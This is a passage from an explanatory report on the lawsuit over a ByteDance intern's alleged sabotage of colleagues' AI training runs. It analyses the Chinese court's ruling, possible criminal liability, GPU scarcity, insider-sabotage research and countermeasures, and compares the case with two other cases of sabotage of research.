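If 20,000 yuan of the 500,000 yuan covered legal costs, matching what ByteDance claimed in expenses, his wages would have been the other 480,000 yuan, or about 13,300 yuan a month for 36 months, which is plausible. If the court took those wages in addition to the 500,000 yuan, the total would be about 980,000 yuan, only 12% of the claim. The two accounts may describe the same order, if the court calculated the payment from his wages and Bloomberg's article mentioned both the wages and the payment. Only the text of the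 judgment would settle this, and it is unpublished.

The court apparently did not order the public apology ByteDance wanted. 凤凰网科技 reports that it rejected both that demand and the 8 million yuan claim, and Tian said it had rejected everything except the payment. Chinese articles relaying Bloomberg's report do not mention an apology. Tian said he had apologised sincerely in front of the judge, and had earlier apologised to colleagues in a large video meeting at the end of July 2024, but neither would be a public apology.

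凤凰网科技 describes ByteDance's appeal as a new lawsuit in one passage, but calls it an appeal elsewhere in the same article, as 字母榜 does. Under China's Civil Procedure Law, a first-instance judgment does not take effect while an appeal is pending, so Tian does not yet have to pay. The appeal court normally reviews only the points the parties raise. Tian says he accepts the payment as fair, and no report mentions an appeal from him. If ByteDance alone appealed, the sum is more likely to rise or stay the same than to fall.

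### Wrongful damage and breach of contract

Lianhe Zaobao reports that ByteDance's main claim was for 8 million yuan in 侵权损失, which Xu translates as "infringement losses". 侵权 is the ordinary Chinese legal term for a tort, a wrongful act that harms someone's rights whether or not the parties have a contract. According to Bloomberg, the court instead found a breach of contract.

Article 1165 of China's Civil Code makes a person liable for harm he causes to another's rights through fault. ByteDance therefore had to prove what Tian did, that he was at fault, what the company lost and that his acts caused the loss. Fault would have been easy to prove, since he admits stopping a colleague's program on purpose.

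A contract claim is simpler because the claimant does not usually have to prove fault. Under Article 577, a party who does not do what the contract requires must put matters right or pay compensation. If the internship agreement told Tian to follow the company's security rules, even one deliberate interference with another person's job could breach it. The finding is therefore consistent with both Tian's account and his colleagues'.

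Article 584 also limits contract damages to losses, including lost profit, that the breach caused and that the person who broke the contract could have foreseen when he signed it. An intern could foresee that disrupting a training job would waste GPU-hours, but he might reasonably argue that he could not foresee the value of a delayed video product. Article 585 lets the parties agree in advance on a sum or a method for calculating damages. ByteDance's agreement is not public, but if it provided for the return of an intern's pay after serious misconduct, that would explain why the payment tracks Tian's wages.

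Under Article 186, a party whose property is damaged by a breach of contract can choose to claim for either the breach or the damage. ByteDance may have changed its choice during the trial or argued breach as a fallback. The court may also have disagreed with the company's description of the dispute. Under the Supreme People's Court's rules on civil evidence, judges should treat such a disagreement as an issue for argument, and the claimant may amend its claim.

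The distinction may also explain why the court rejected the request for an apology. Article 179 lists an apology among the general forms of civil liability, but courts mostly order one when someone has harmed a person's reputation or similar personal rights. Article 577 does not list it among the usual remedies for breach of contract. If the court decided the case as a contract dispute, it would have had little reason to order an apology.

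### An intern's legal position

Tian was a student throughout his internship, and this affects which law applies. Under a 1995 opinion of China's Ministry of Labour, students who work in their spare time are not in employment and do not need a labour contract. Courts often treat an internship as an ordinary civil contract, but they have made exceptions, particularly for students close to graduation who work like regular staff.

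ByteDance seems to have taken that view. Employment disputes in China normally go to a labour arbitration committee before they reach a court, but the company filed a civil suit, and none of the reports mentions arbitration.

It would be surprising for an employee to lose all their wages. National wage rules let an employer recover losses from an employee under the labour contract, but deductions may not exceed 20% of each month's wages or leave less than the minimum wage. These rules cover employees, so they may not protect a student on a civil contract. Tian's intern status may therefore have made it easier for the court to take back his pay, even though suing an intern for 8 million yuan looked harsh.

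### Why the loss was hard to prove

According to 字母榜, Tian said the court had set the payment at its discretion. Chinese courts do this when they find that someone caused harm but the evidence does not establish the amount. If he is right, the gap between 8 million and 500,000 yuan may exist mainly because ByteDance could not prove how much it had lost.

To prove the full sum, ByteDance would have had to link particular failures to Tian, which is difficult because training jobs also crash and hang without sabotage. Suppose Goku's jobs stopped 60 times in two months and the logs linked 15 of those stops to his account. ByteDance could count the GPU-hours lost in those 15, but it could not simply add the other 45, even if it strongly suspected him, because hardware faults and bugs would have caused some of them. Damage from corrupted results would be harder to measure, since experts might disagree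 about whether sabotage or a weak method had produced a weak model.

It would then have had to put a price on the lost computing time. Article 1184 of the Civil Code values damaged property at its market price when the loss occurred, or by another reasonable method. The rental price would be a natural choice for GPU-hours. But Tian's lawyers could have answered that a research project had no revenue to lose, or that the company would have paid for the same machines and salaries anyway.

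Courts may reject losses that a company claims but does not prove. City News Service's *Worker Fired for Using AI at Work Wins 46,000 Yuan* describes a Beijing insurer that dismissed an employee for uploading a spreadsheet to an AI tool. The insurer lost partly because it could not show that the upload had caused any actual loss. The case is only partly comparable to deliberate sabotage, because it concerned whether the dismissal was lawful and the judges found no intent to leak secrets.

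The size of the claim is also weak evidence about the damage. Filing a claim of about 8 million yuan costs roughly 68,000 yuan under the national fee scale, so court fees would not have deterred ByteDance from asking for more. The company may have chosen 8 million because its records supported that much, or it may have chosen a large round number to show how seriously it took the matter. The latter would fit the insiders' explanation that the suit was meant to deter others.

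Neither sum is therefore a good estimate of what ByteDance lost. If Tian has described the payment correctly, it mainly reflects what the company had paid him. His former colleagues may be right about the damage despite the small payment, but the 8 million yuan claim does not prove it.

### Could the case have been criminal?

Article 286 of China's Criminal Law punishes sabotage of computer information systems. It covers three kinds of conduct:

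- interfering with a system's functions so that it cannot run normally;
- deleting, changing or adding to its data or application programs;
- deliberately making and spreading viruses or other destructive programs that disrupt normal operation.

All three require serious consequences. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or more than five if the consequences are especially serious. Prosecutors have used the article against an AI engineer who deleted his company's training data, and a Beijing court sentenced him to five years and ten months, according to 星島頭條's *AI算法工程師做內鬼 17小時清空公司AI遊戲89TB數據* (2026).

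The financial threshold is low. A 2011 interpretation by China's highest court and prosecution service classes an economic loss of 10,000 yuan as serious and 50,000 yuan as especially serious. The loss can include direct damage and the necessary cost of restoring data or functions. At $2 per GPU-hour, 10,000 yuan buys about 690 GPU-hours, or 11 hours of a frozen job on 64 GPUs. If judges accepted wasted GPU-hours as direct damage, one such job left frozen overnight could come close to the threshold.

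It is less certain that stopping a colleague's job counts as sabotaging a system. The cluster kept running, and users kill processes every day. A prosecutor could reply that the training job was an application program, or that software written to make it hang was destructive. Altering PyTorch, as the former colleagues allege, looks closer to the second kind of conduct. But in Guiding Case 145 the Supreme People's Court held that changing a system's data to gain control of it is not sabotage under Article 286 if the system's functions suffer no substantial damage and it still runs normally. Tian's lawyers could argue that a cluster is still running if its jobs run but give bad results. Prosecutors could answer that a machine whose main purpose is training models isn't running normally if it can't train them correctly.

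No report of a prosecution has appeared. The version of the 5 November notice in the article carried by 凤凰网科技 in July 2026 does not mention a report to the police about Tian, so he was probably not among the 11 cases the company referred to the police in 2024. DoNews says that his conduct was a breach of contract but not a crime, but it gives no source. A civil court's finding of breach does not decide whether a crime took place.

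Nobody has explained publicly why ByteDance chose a civil suit over a criminal complaint. It may have doubted that its evidence would meet the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. A civil court needs only a high probability, which login records that narrow the suspects to two people might satisfy. ByteDance may also have wanted to keep control of the case, since it can settle or withdraw a lawsuit but cannot stop a prosecution. A police investigation could also have required it to hand over research code and cluster records.

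The company may also have thought prison too severe for a student, or the police may have declined to act after an informal approach. A civil suit let the company seek the public apology, which a conviction would not necessarily have brought. Prosecutors could in principle still open a case until 2034, because Article 87 of the Criminal Law sets a limitation period of ten years for an offence with a maximum sentence of five years.

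## Why would a researcher disrupt colleagues' runs, and what can an employer do?

ByteDance and Tian both trace the interference to scarce GPUs. In its notice, ByteDance blamed Tian's discontent with how the team allocated resources, while Tian told Bloomberg he was freeing computing power for other researchers.

The two motives overlap, because someone who stops a colleague's program when other people need the GPUs is also unhappy with how the team shares them. ByteDance did not claim in its notice that the intern wanted more GPUs for himself. 字母榜 reports that he said he was never short of GPUs, but he could still have objected to someone else's share.

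A shortage of GPUs explains some of the alleged acts better than others. Tian's former colleagues say that his own project used at least a thousand GPUs and that his first target, in March 2024, was an image project with at most 100. Taking all of those would have given his project at most 10% more. If the colleagues are right about March, rivalry over research results explains what he did then better than a shortage of GPUs does. A dispute over GPUs becomes more plausible from June, when the colleagues say managers shifted GPUs towards Goku.

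### How researchers compete for GPUs

Even the companies that make AI chips run short of them. In *Even Nvidia's own research teams can't get enough GPUs*, Goldman (2026) reports that Bryan Catanzaro, Nvidia's head of applied deep learning research, spends much of his time trying to get computing power for his teams, and that the chief executive sometimes tells him customers have already bought it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has called allocating GPUs "pain and suffering".

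The most detailed account concerns Google and comes from a Bloomberg report in The Star, *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026). Andrew Dai, a former Google researcher, said that a large training run in 2024 led the company to pause some research projects for about three months, and that some people abandoned their work. He said that researchers who want more computing power now often choose short-term questions whose answers might improve the next version of Gemini, Google's main model. Priority rules therefore affect what people study as well as how long they wait. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity* (2026) that researchers need many chips to test new ideas at a large enough scale.

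Google Brain, a former Google AI laboratory, used to give each researcher credits to spend in an internal market where the price of chips rose and fell with demand. Anna Goldie, who worked there, told Bloomberg that teammates bonded by pooling their credits and using one another's while the owners slept or were on holiday. The owners had agreed to this, which is the main difference from stopping a colleague's program without asking.

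Waiting for GPUs does more harm when a publication deadline is near. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) describes a GPU cluster where the median wait was nearly two hours for a job on one GPU and two days for a job on several. If a researcher has ten days left before a conference deadline, and each of her experiments takes a day and depends on the one before, she can run ten without a queue but only three with a two-day wait before each. Deadlines are a weak explanation for the sabotage in June and July 2024, though, because NeurIPS had closed to new papers on 22 May.

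Waiting in the queue is especially irritating when the GPUs appear idle. While jobs on that cluster waited for days, its GPUs worked at 29% of their computing capacity. *DeepShare* (2026) reports 19.8% over one week on a university cluster with 219 GPUs, where groups used up their fixed quotas in bursts and then left their allocations idle. People also have good reason to keep GPUs they aren't using, because giving them up can mean another two days in the queue.

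A job with low GPU use may look idle while it is reading data, saving a checkpoint or running a test whose result its owner needs. Someone waiting in that queue might feel justified in stopping a colleague's job because it looks idle, but would often be wrong.

A cluster can instead reclaim idle GPUs by rule. *The National Research Platform* (2025) describes a shared American research cluster with over 1,400 GPUs. Average use rose from 21.49% to 31.37% after the operators introduced reservations for one sought-after GPU model, although other changes in the same period may have helped. On 1,400 GPUs, that increase is equivalent to nearly 140 more running full time. The platform also interrupts low-priority jobs when more important work arrives, but the owners of those jobs know the rule in advance, unlike Tian's target.

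### The CERT model

Most colleagues who wait in the same queue never sabotage anyone, so scarcity can't be the whole explanation. The best-known model of how an employee's grievance leads to sabotage comes from CERT, a cybersecurity programme at Carnegie Mellon University. *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures* (Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak, 2008) draws on a study of about 150 insider crimes between 1996 and 2002. Forty-nine were sabotage, and 30 of those had files detailed enough to model.

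Insider sabotage begins with an employee's expectation, such as control over a system or freedom to use it in a certain way. The expectation grows if managers keep meeting it without setting limits. Then something takes away the freedom or recognition the employee is used to, for example a new supervisor who enforces old rules. The employee's resentment may show first in his behaviour, perhaps in quarrels or missed work, and later in technical preparations, such as installing hacking tools or creating a secret account. If nobody intervenes, he may attack.

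Managers can make this worse by falling into what Moore and colleagues call the trust trap. They trust their staff, so they monitor less and find fewer warning signs. That makes the risk look low, which seems to justify the trust.

| Stage | In the CERT cases | In Tian's case |
|---|---|---|
| Unmet expectation | All 30 modelled cases | ByteDance's stated motive fits; Tian denies being short of GPUs |
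| Triggering event | 92% of the 49 attacked after a bad event at work | The shift of GPUs to Goku fits a start in June but not in March |
| Warning signs in behaviour | 97% of the 30 had already worried supervisors or coworkers | No published account describes any |
| Technical preparation | 87% of the 30 made preparations that the organisation missed | Former colleagues say they found apparent disruption tools in his directory, but only after the harm |
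| The act | 59% of the 49 were former employees, and 57% had no authorised access at the time | He was still an intern, with access |

The first two rows are weak support for the model, because almost any workplace dispute involves a disappointment and an event that triggered it. The last row matters more to an employer, because most of the CERT saboteurs attacked after they had left or while suspended, whereas Tian worked alongside the people whose training runs he disrupted. A company that followed the usual advice and concentrated on departing staff would not have been watching him.

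Moore and colleagues warn that their findings cannot be generalised with any confidence to other cases. They chose the 30 cases by how much information was available, and investigators who already know that someone committed sabotage will tend to find warning signs in that person's past. They also had no comparison group of disappointed employees who did nothing. If 2,000 of a company's 10,000 staff felt let down over resources and one of them became its only saboteur, the grievance would be present in every sabotage case, but only one in 2,000 people with the grievance would commit sabotage.

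The model is therefore more useful for deciding when managers should explain a decision or check who has access to what than for identifying suspects, which it does poorly. One such time is when they move several hundred GPUs between projects.

### What an employer can do

CERT based its recommended countermeasures on expert opinion because the case files rarely contained evidence of what worked. The measures below should be judged partly by how well they would have worked under each account of what Tian did.

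A team can publish each project's GPU quota, the reason for it and the date of the next review. It can also let people appeal, including when a colleague is holding GPUs without using them. Appeals need quick answers, because a decision after three weeks is useless to someone with a deadline in ten days. If Tian's account is true, this might have prevented the affair, since IT之家 relays that he went around normal procedure to solve the problem himself. If he wanted to hold back rival research, as the anonymous open letter alleges, a fair appeal would have made no difference. Open rules also don't add GPUs, and they show people whose projects lose out exactly how much they have lost.

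People should be able to change only what their current work requires, whatever their rank. A junior intern who maintains a dataset needs write access to it, while a senior manager who only reads results does not. Moore and colleagues describe how companies lose track of access when, for example, a manager gives a developer an administrator password during a busy period and then leaves without anyone else knowing. Rights that expire with the project would prevent this, though they would interrupt some work when a project overruns. They would have done less to stop Tian if he needed the same rights for his legitimate work.

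An intern who leads an important project should have a supervisor who understands the code and checks the jobs running under the intern's account. This is hard when the intern knows the method better than anyone else. The supervisor may also have a stake in the intern's project, so complaints from a rival project should go to someone outside both projects.

Moore and colleagues advise employers to disable all of a person's access before telling them they are dismissed. During an investigation, the employer has to act sooner and on weaker evidence. According to the former colleagues, the team leader questioned Tian a day before anyone found the suspicious files in his directory, and a guilty person could have deleted them overnight. It would have been safer to copy the files and logs first, then block both people who had logged in to the machine with the altered code from changing shared files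 or stopping jobs. Restricting both would be less accusatory than restricting one, though it would still hurt an innocent researcher with a deadline that week.

A reprimand can stop bad behaviour or make a resentful person angrier, and Moore and colleagues suggest offering help as well as punishment. That is sensible for someone who has been quarrelling over quotas, but once a person has deliberately damaged a colleague's work, the employer has to put the colleague's interests first.

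Some of these measures rely on coworkers to speak up. Greitzer, Noonan and colleagues (2010), in a report for the United States Department of Energy, note that in many insider crimes managers and coworkers had seen signs of stress or resentment but nobody reported them. People may be reluctant to report a friend over a bad mood. Asking them to report unexplained changes to shared code would be easier, and such changes are much better evidence of sabotage.

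### Does punishment deter?

ByteDance used almost every punishment open to a private company against Tian, including dismissal, a report to industry alliances and a lawsuit. It still publishes disciplinary notices. The one for the second quarter of 2026 covers mainland China and lists 114 dismissals, according to IT之家 (2026). ByteDance referred eight of those people to the judicial authorities and sued six. It reported some offenders to an industry alliance and published their full names, whereas in 2024 it had given staff only Tian's surname.

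IT之家 mostly describes leaks of confidential information and social media posts that ByteDance considers false. One intern lost an internship for posting insults about colleagues and rumours about the company's culture. Punishing such posts strictly may deter leaks, but it could also make staff nervous about complaining internally, and employers should want early warnings such as complaints about unfair quotas.

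How well a penalty deters sabotage depends on the chance of getting caught. If a would-be saboteur puts that chance at 5%, a payment of 500,000 yuan has an expected cost of 25,000 yuan. If logs raise his estimate to 50%, the expected cost rises to 250,000 yuan. ByteDance could probably deter more sabotage by making it easier to trace than by asking a court for larger damages.

By October 2026 Tian's start-up had raised nearly $30 million at a valuation of $200 million. Its investors include 5Y Capital and IDG Capital, which both confirmed their investment, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by 凤凰网科技. The company has ten staff, some also from ByteDance, but no name or product. It is using ideas from the prize-winning paper to develop a world model, an AI system that simulates how the physical world behaves. Tian plans to release the full model in 2027.

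The payment the court ordered is about 0.2% of the money raised, though that money belongs to the company and he cannot use it to pay ByteDance. The investors were presumably funding his research, and their investment is no evidence that the interference helped him. He might have raised as much or more without it. An intern who read only the two figures might miss this and conclude that sabotage has few lasting consequences.

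Industry alliances have little power over founders, who don't need a large company to hire them. Founding a company also frees them from a large company's computing quotas. Several former Google researchers told Bloomberg that they had better access to computing as founders than at Google. A typical intern without a famous paper has far more to fear from a report that other employers can see. Employment sanctions are therefore weakest against exceptional researchers, who may also have wide access because their work is important.

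### Is the lesson to distrust interns?

Tian had been at ByteDance for about three years, longer than many permanent employees stay at a technology company, so ByteDance had had plenty of time to get to know him. That makes it hard to blame the sabotage simply on trusting an intern too much, though interns often have less to lose than permanent staff, and a company may know little about them when they arrive.

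Tian's access mattered more than his job title, because a permanent engineer with the same permissions could have done the same things. In the CERT study, 86% of the saboteurs held technical positions, and 90% had received administrator or other privileged access when they were hired.

A rule that kept interns off the main cluster would also have kept Tian from much of the research that won the NeurIPS award. Other interns would probably get around the rule by borrowing a colleague's account, which would make the login records useless for finding a saboteur. A company can instead give every new intern and employee narrow permissions at first and widen them as the work requires.

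## How does the case compare with other insider damage to research?

Two other men, like Tian, used their work access to damage colleagues' research. An engineer in Beijing deleted another team's models and training data overnight in September 2024. At the University of Michigan, a researcher spoiled a colleague's cell cultures over several months around 2010. Courts sentenced both men, and official accounts describe their actions in far more detail than ByteDance has published about Tian's.

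### The deleted files in Beijing

The engineer, whom prosecutors identify only by his surname, Wang, joined a technology company in January 2024 and worked in a department that made short dramas with AI. The prosecution service's newspaper, Procuratorate Daily, published the fullest account of his case, which the news site Hualong (华龙网) reposted as *员工为干私活腾空间用代码17小时删光公司89TB数据，被判赔20.4万元* (2026).

That summer the company reorganised and moved Wang's department to a new cluster. Between 23 July and 5 August the department told its staff three times that they must move their files and would no longer be allowed to use the old cluster. Everyone, including Wang, replied that they had received the message. His old login still worked four weeks after the last notice.

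He used it at about four in the afternoon on 3 September. He couldn't find his own department's folder, so he opened one belonging to the AI games department and tried to list its contents. When the system was slow to respond, he cancelled the listing. He then ran a command with full administrator rights that deleted everything in the folder without asking for confirmation, and left work.

The command ran for more than 17 hours before operations staff noticed a problem, traced it to Wang's computer and stopped it. According to 星島頭條, it had deleted 89 terabytes, including models the company had developed for generating and rendering 3D objects and training material the games department had built up over years. If the command deleted data at a steady rate, it removed about five terabytes an hour, so someone checking the cluster that evening could have saved most of the data.

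The company dismissed Wang on 4 September. The games department stopped all development and spent nearly 20 days on recovery, which restored most of the files.

Establishing why Wang had done it took much longer. The company went to the police on 22 October, and they arrested him on 27 November. He said he had thought the old cluster was abandoned and had not known that it still held another department's data. He had some reason to think so, since his own department had just moved out.

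Prosecutors then searched Wang's phone and found messages to an outside engineer surnamed Gao, whose model Wang had agreed to train on the company's machines. In one message Wang mentioned someone who had lost his job for running a task on company resources, so Wang knew the risk. On the morning of the deletion the two were still discussing changes to the model. A month later Wang told Gao that he might not have as much computing power in his next job, and that he would dare to do it again.

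Prosecutors concluded that Wang had deleted the files to make room for the model he was training on the side. The quoted messages are strong evidence of the private project, but none mentions the games department's files. His actions at the keyboard are better evidence about the deletion. He had already failed to find his own department's folder, and he erased a different one without waiting to see its contents.

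The court accepted the prosecution's case in full. On 4 March 2026 it sentenced the intern to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay the company about 204,000 yuan. His appeal failed on 26 June. The Supreme People's Procuratorate publicised the case that August as Beijing's first criminal case of sabotaging an AI model, according to 每日经济新闻's *北京首例破坏AI模型刑案落槌* (2026).

Prosecutors had to argue that the law on sabotaging computer systems covers a model still in development. Their expert reasoned that the company had finished building the training system, which could process data automatically over long periods, and that deleting the data had stopped it from working properly. This reasoning would help a prosecutor in a case like ByteDance's, although one Beijing judgment does not bind other courts.

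The company's way of counting its loss would help less in Tian's case, because the main loss his admitted interference would have caused is idle or wasted GPU time. The company's accountants found more than 160,000 yuan in wages and more than 40,000 yuan in computing used for the recovery and related work. Prosecutors also said GPUs stood idle while staff repaired the system, but the audited figures, as reported by 华龙网, do not list idle time separately.

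### The spoiled cell cultures in Michigan

Heather Ames was a doctoral student in Theo Ross's laboratory at the University of Michigan. She grew cells in dishes of growth medium, a nutrient liquid, and ran Western blots, which use antibodies to show whether a sample contains a particular protein.

*Two counts of misconduct* (Waters and Grant, 2011) says she first noticed in 2010 that she kept making the same mistakes, while Scientific American's *Lab Sabotage* says she suspected tampering in 2009. Someone had swapped the lids on her cell cultures, her blots contained extra antibodies, and there was alcohol in her growth medium.

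A tired student can put a lid on the wrong dish or add an antibody twice, but alcohol in the medium is much harder to explain as clumsiness. When her experiments keep failing, she looks more careless because she is the person present at each one. A researcher whose training runs keep failing is in a similar position, since the code and settings are hers and her colleagues' jobs may be running normally.

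Ames set up two security cameras. A day later she took her cultures out of the refrigerator and found alcohol in them again. The footage showed Vipul Bhrigu, a postdoctoral researcher in the same laboratory, removing his own experiments from the refrigerator, then returning with a spray bottle of ethanol and rummaging inside.

The United States Office of Research Integrity (ORI) oversees misconduct cases in federally funded health research. In *Findings of Research Misconduct* (Federal Register, 2011), ORI found that Bhrigu had tampered with materials for five experiments, switched the labels on four dishes of cells, and added ethanol to Ames's medium to kill her cells.

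Adding ethanol was like killing a training job, because Ames could see that the experiment had failed. Switching labels was closer to altering a checkpoint. The cells stay healthy and the test works, but the result belongs to a different sample, and the researcher may report it in good faith. ORI treated the tampering as falsification of data because it caused false results to enter the research record, even though Bhrigu had not recorded them himself.

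ORI also held it against him that he had kept up the deception for several months. He first denied everything to the university police and confessed only when they told him a camera had recorded him. *The Peculiar Case of a Postdoc Sabotaging His Colleague's Cell Cultures* (Moseman, 2010) reports that he later said he had acted out of "internal pressure" and hoped to slow Ames down. The anonymous open letter attributes a similar motive to Tian, which he disputes.

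A court sentenced Bhrigu for malicious destruction of personal property, a misdemeanour that Moseman associates with vandalised cars. The Office of Research Integrity barred him for three years from United States government contracts and most other federal funding.

### Finding the damage and finding the person

| | Tian, ByteDance | Wang, Beijing | Bhrigu, Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Intern on the affected team; former colleagues say he also logged in to the machine with altered code | Old login to a cluster his department had left, with administrator rights | Normal access to a shared laboratory and refrigerator |
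| Visibility | Programs that stopped or hung, by his own account; corrupted runs too, according to former colleagues | A department's files disappeared | Failed experiments that looked like Ames's mistakes |
| Detection lag | At most two months on ByteDance's start date, or about four and a half on the former colleagues', if suspicion began on 30 July as they say | About 17 hours to find the damage; dismissal the same day | Up to several months |
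| Proof | His admission that he stopped another intern's program; login records and altered code that former colleagues describe but have not published | Process traced to his computer; phone messages showing a motive | Video, then a confession |
| Sanction | Dismissal; 500,000 yuan and forfeited wages, according to Bloomberg; ByteDance's appeal pending in mid-October 2026, according to 字母榜 | Dismissal; five years and ten months in prison; 204,000 yuan | Misdemeanour sentence; three-year federal funding ban |

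People noticed Wang's deletion quickly because a whole department depended on the missing files, and nobody could mistake their absence for a poor experiment. Even so, the command ran all night. Bhrigu's interference affected one student's work, and she had to rule out her own mistakes before she could reasonably suspect anyone else.

Once people knew about the damage, Wang was easy to identify because he had used his own login and computer. If he had used an account shared by the whole department, staff would have noticed the missing files just as soon but might have struggled to identify who was responsible. His intent was harder to prove, and without the messages on his phone he might have persuaded a court that he had only been careless.

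In the Michigan case, by contrast, it was harder to identify the person responsible than to establish intent. Ames could not tell who it was until she had the video, which left little doubt that the act was deliberate, because there is no innocent reason to spray ethanol on a colleague's cells.

If the former colleagues are right, ByteDance's investigators faced both problems, because the login records left two suspects and Tian had an innocent explanation. Tian later admitted stopping the other intern's program, but that admission doesn't establish who, if anyone, corrupted training runs.

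Ames's method would be expensive on a training cluster. A camera records only what happens after someone installs it, so she had to risk a few more dishes while waiting for Bhrigu to strike again, unaware that he was being watched. If ByteDance had secretly monitored a project with 1,000 GPUs while waiting for another attack, each day of work that was entirely lost would have wasted 24,000 GPU-hours, or $48,000 at $2 an hour. Logs that already cover past activity avoid this expense if they identify a person and the saboteur cannot edit them.

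The former colleagues say the team leader questioned Tian at once. Doing so gave up any chance of catching him in the act, the way Ames caught Bhrigu, but it may have prevented further damage. With a thousand GPUs at stake, it was probably the better choice.

The punishments were not proportional to how long the interference lasted. Wang went to prison for one command, while Bhrigu got a misdemeanour sentence for months of deliberate tampering. Differences between the countries' laws explain much of the gap, but the kind of damage also matters. Wang's company could add up what it spent on wages and computing for one recovery with a clear beginning and end, and the total was well above the threshold at which Chinese law allows more than five years in prison. It is much harder to put a price on months of experiments that a student repeated because she thought she had made mistakes.

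Tian was ordered to pay about two and a half times as much as Wang, but the amounts are a poor measure of who did more harm. Wang's payment reflects what the company spent repairing the damage, while Tian's, by his own account, mostly reflects his wages.

### How far three cases can support a general claim

These cases show that a colleague can interfere with research for months while the victim looks for an ordinary fault, and that obvious destruction can be found within a day. We can't tell from them how common either kind of sabotage is or how long hidden sabotage usually lasts, because undiscovered cases are missing.

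*Sabotaged Scientist Sues Yale and Her Lab Chief* (Enserink, 2014) reports that some scientists believe research sabotage is more common than the few known cases suggest. It describes a lawsuit by Magdalena Koziol, a former postdoctoral researcher at Yale, who accused a colleague of poisoning her zebrafish. She also sued the university and her former supervisor, who she said became hostile and unsupportive after the sabotage came to light. If victims expect that reaction, some will stay silent even when they have good evidence.

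Some of Wang's misconduct could easily have stayed hidden. Prosecutors say he had secretly used the company's computing for outside work over a long period, and that the evidence came from his phone, which they searched because of the deletion. If he had found enough free space that afternoon, he might have gone on training Gao's model without anyone noticing.

Even a discovered case may not become public. ByteDance said nothing publicly about its intern until anonymous messages spread two months after the dismissal, and the Procuratorate publicised Wang's case 23 months after the deletion. ORI could investigate Bhrigu because a federal grant paid for the research. If a company quietly dismisses a saboteur working on a privately funded project, there may be no public trace of the case.

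The missing cases also make the known detection lags look too short. Suppose a team has a 10% chance each month of recognising quiet sabotage, the saboteur leaves after six months, and anything not noticed by then is never discovered. The team would catch about 47% of such saboteurs, after an average of about three months. Anyone who studied only those cases would conclude that quiet sabotage takes about three months to detect, even though the team had missed more than half of the saboteurs.

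The three men differed in much more than how visible their damage was, which limits the comparison. Wang acted once and made no apparent effort to hide, while Bhrigu worked in a laboratory with no record of who touched which dish. A careful saboteur could delete files through someone else's account, and a clumsy one could corrupt a training run so badly that the loss curve showed it within minutes. The contrast between obvious and subtle damage is still believable, mainly because of how training runs work and ordinarily fail. The three cases illustrate the contrast but add little statistical support.

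A company could get better evidence by investigating a random sample of its unexplained failures, not just the suspicious ones. If it examined 300 thoroughly enough to recognise any sabotage and found none, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 100 such failures was deliberate. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in 1,000, it would have to investigate about 3,000, which few companies would pay for.
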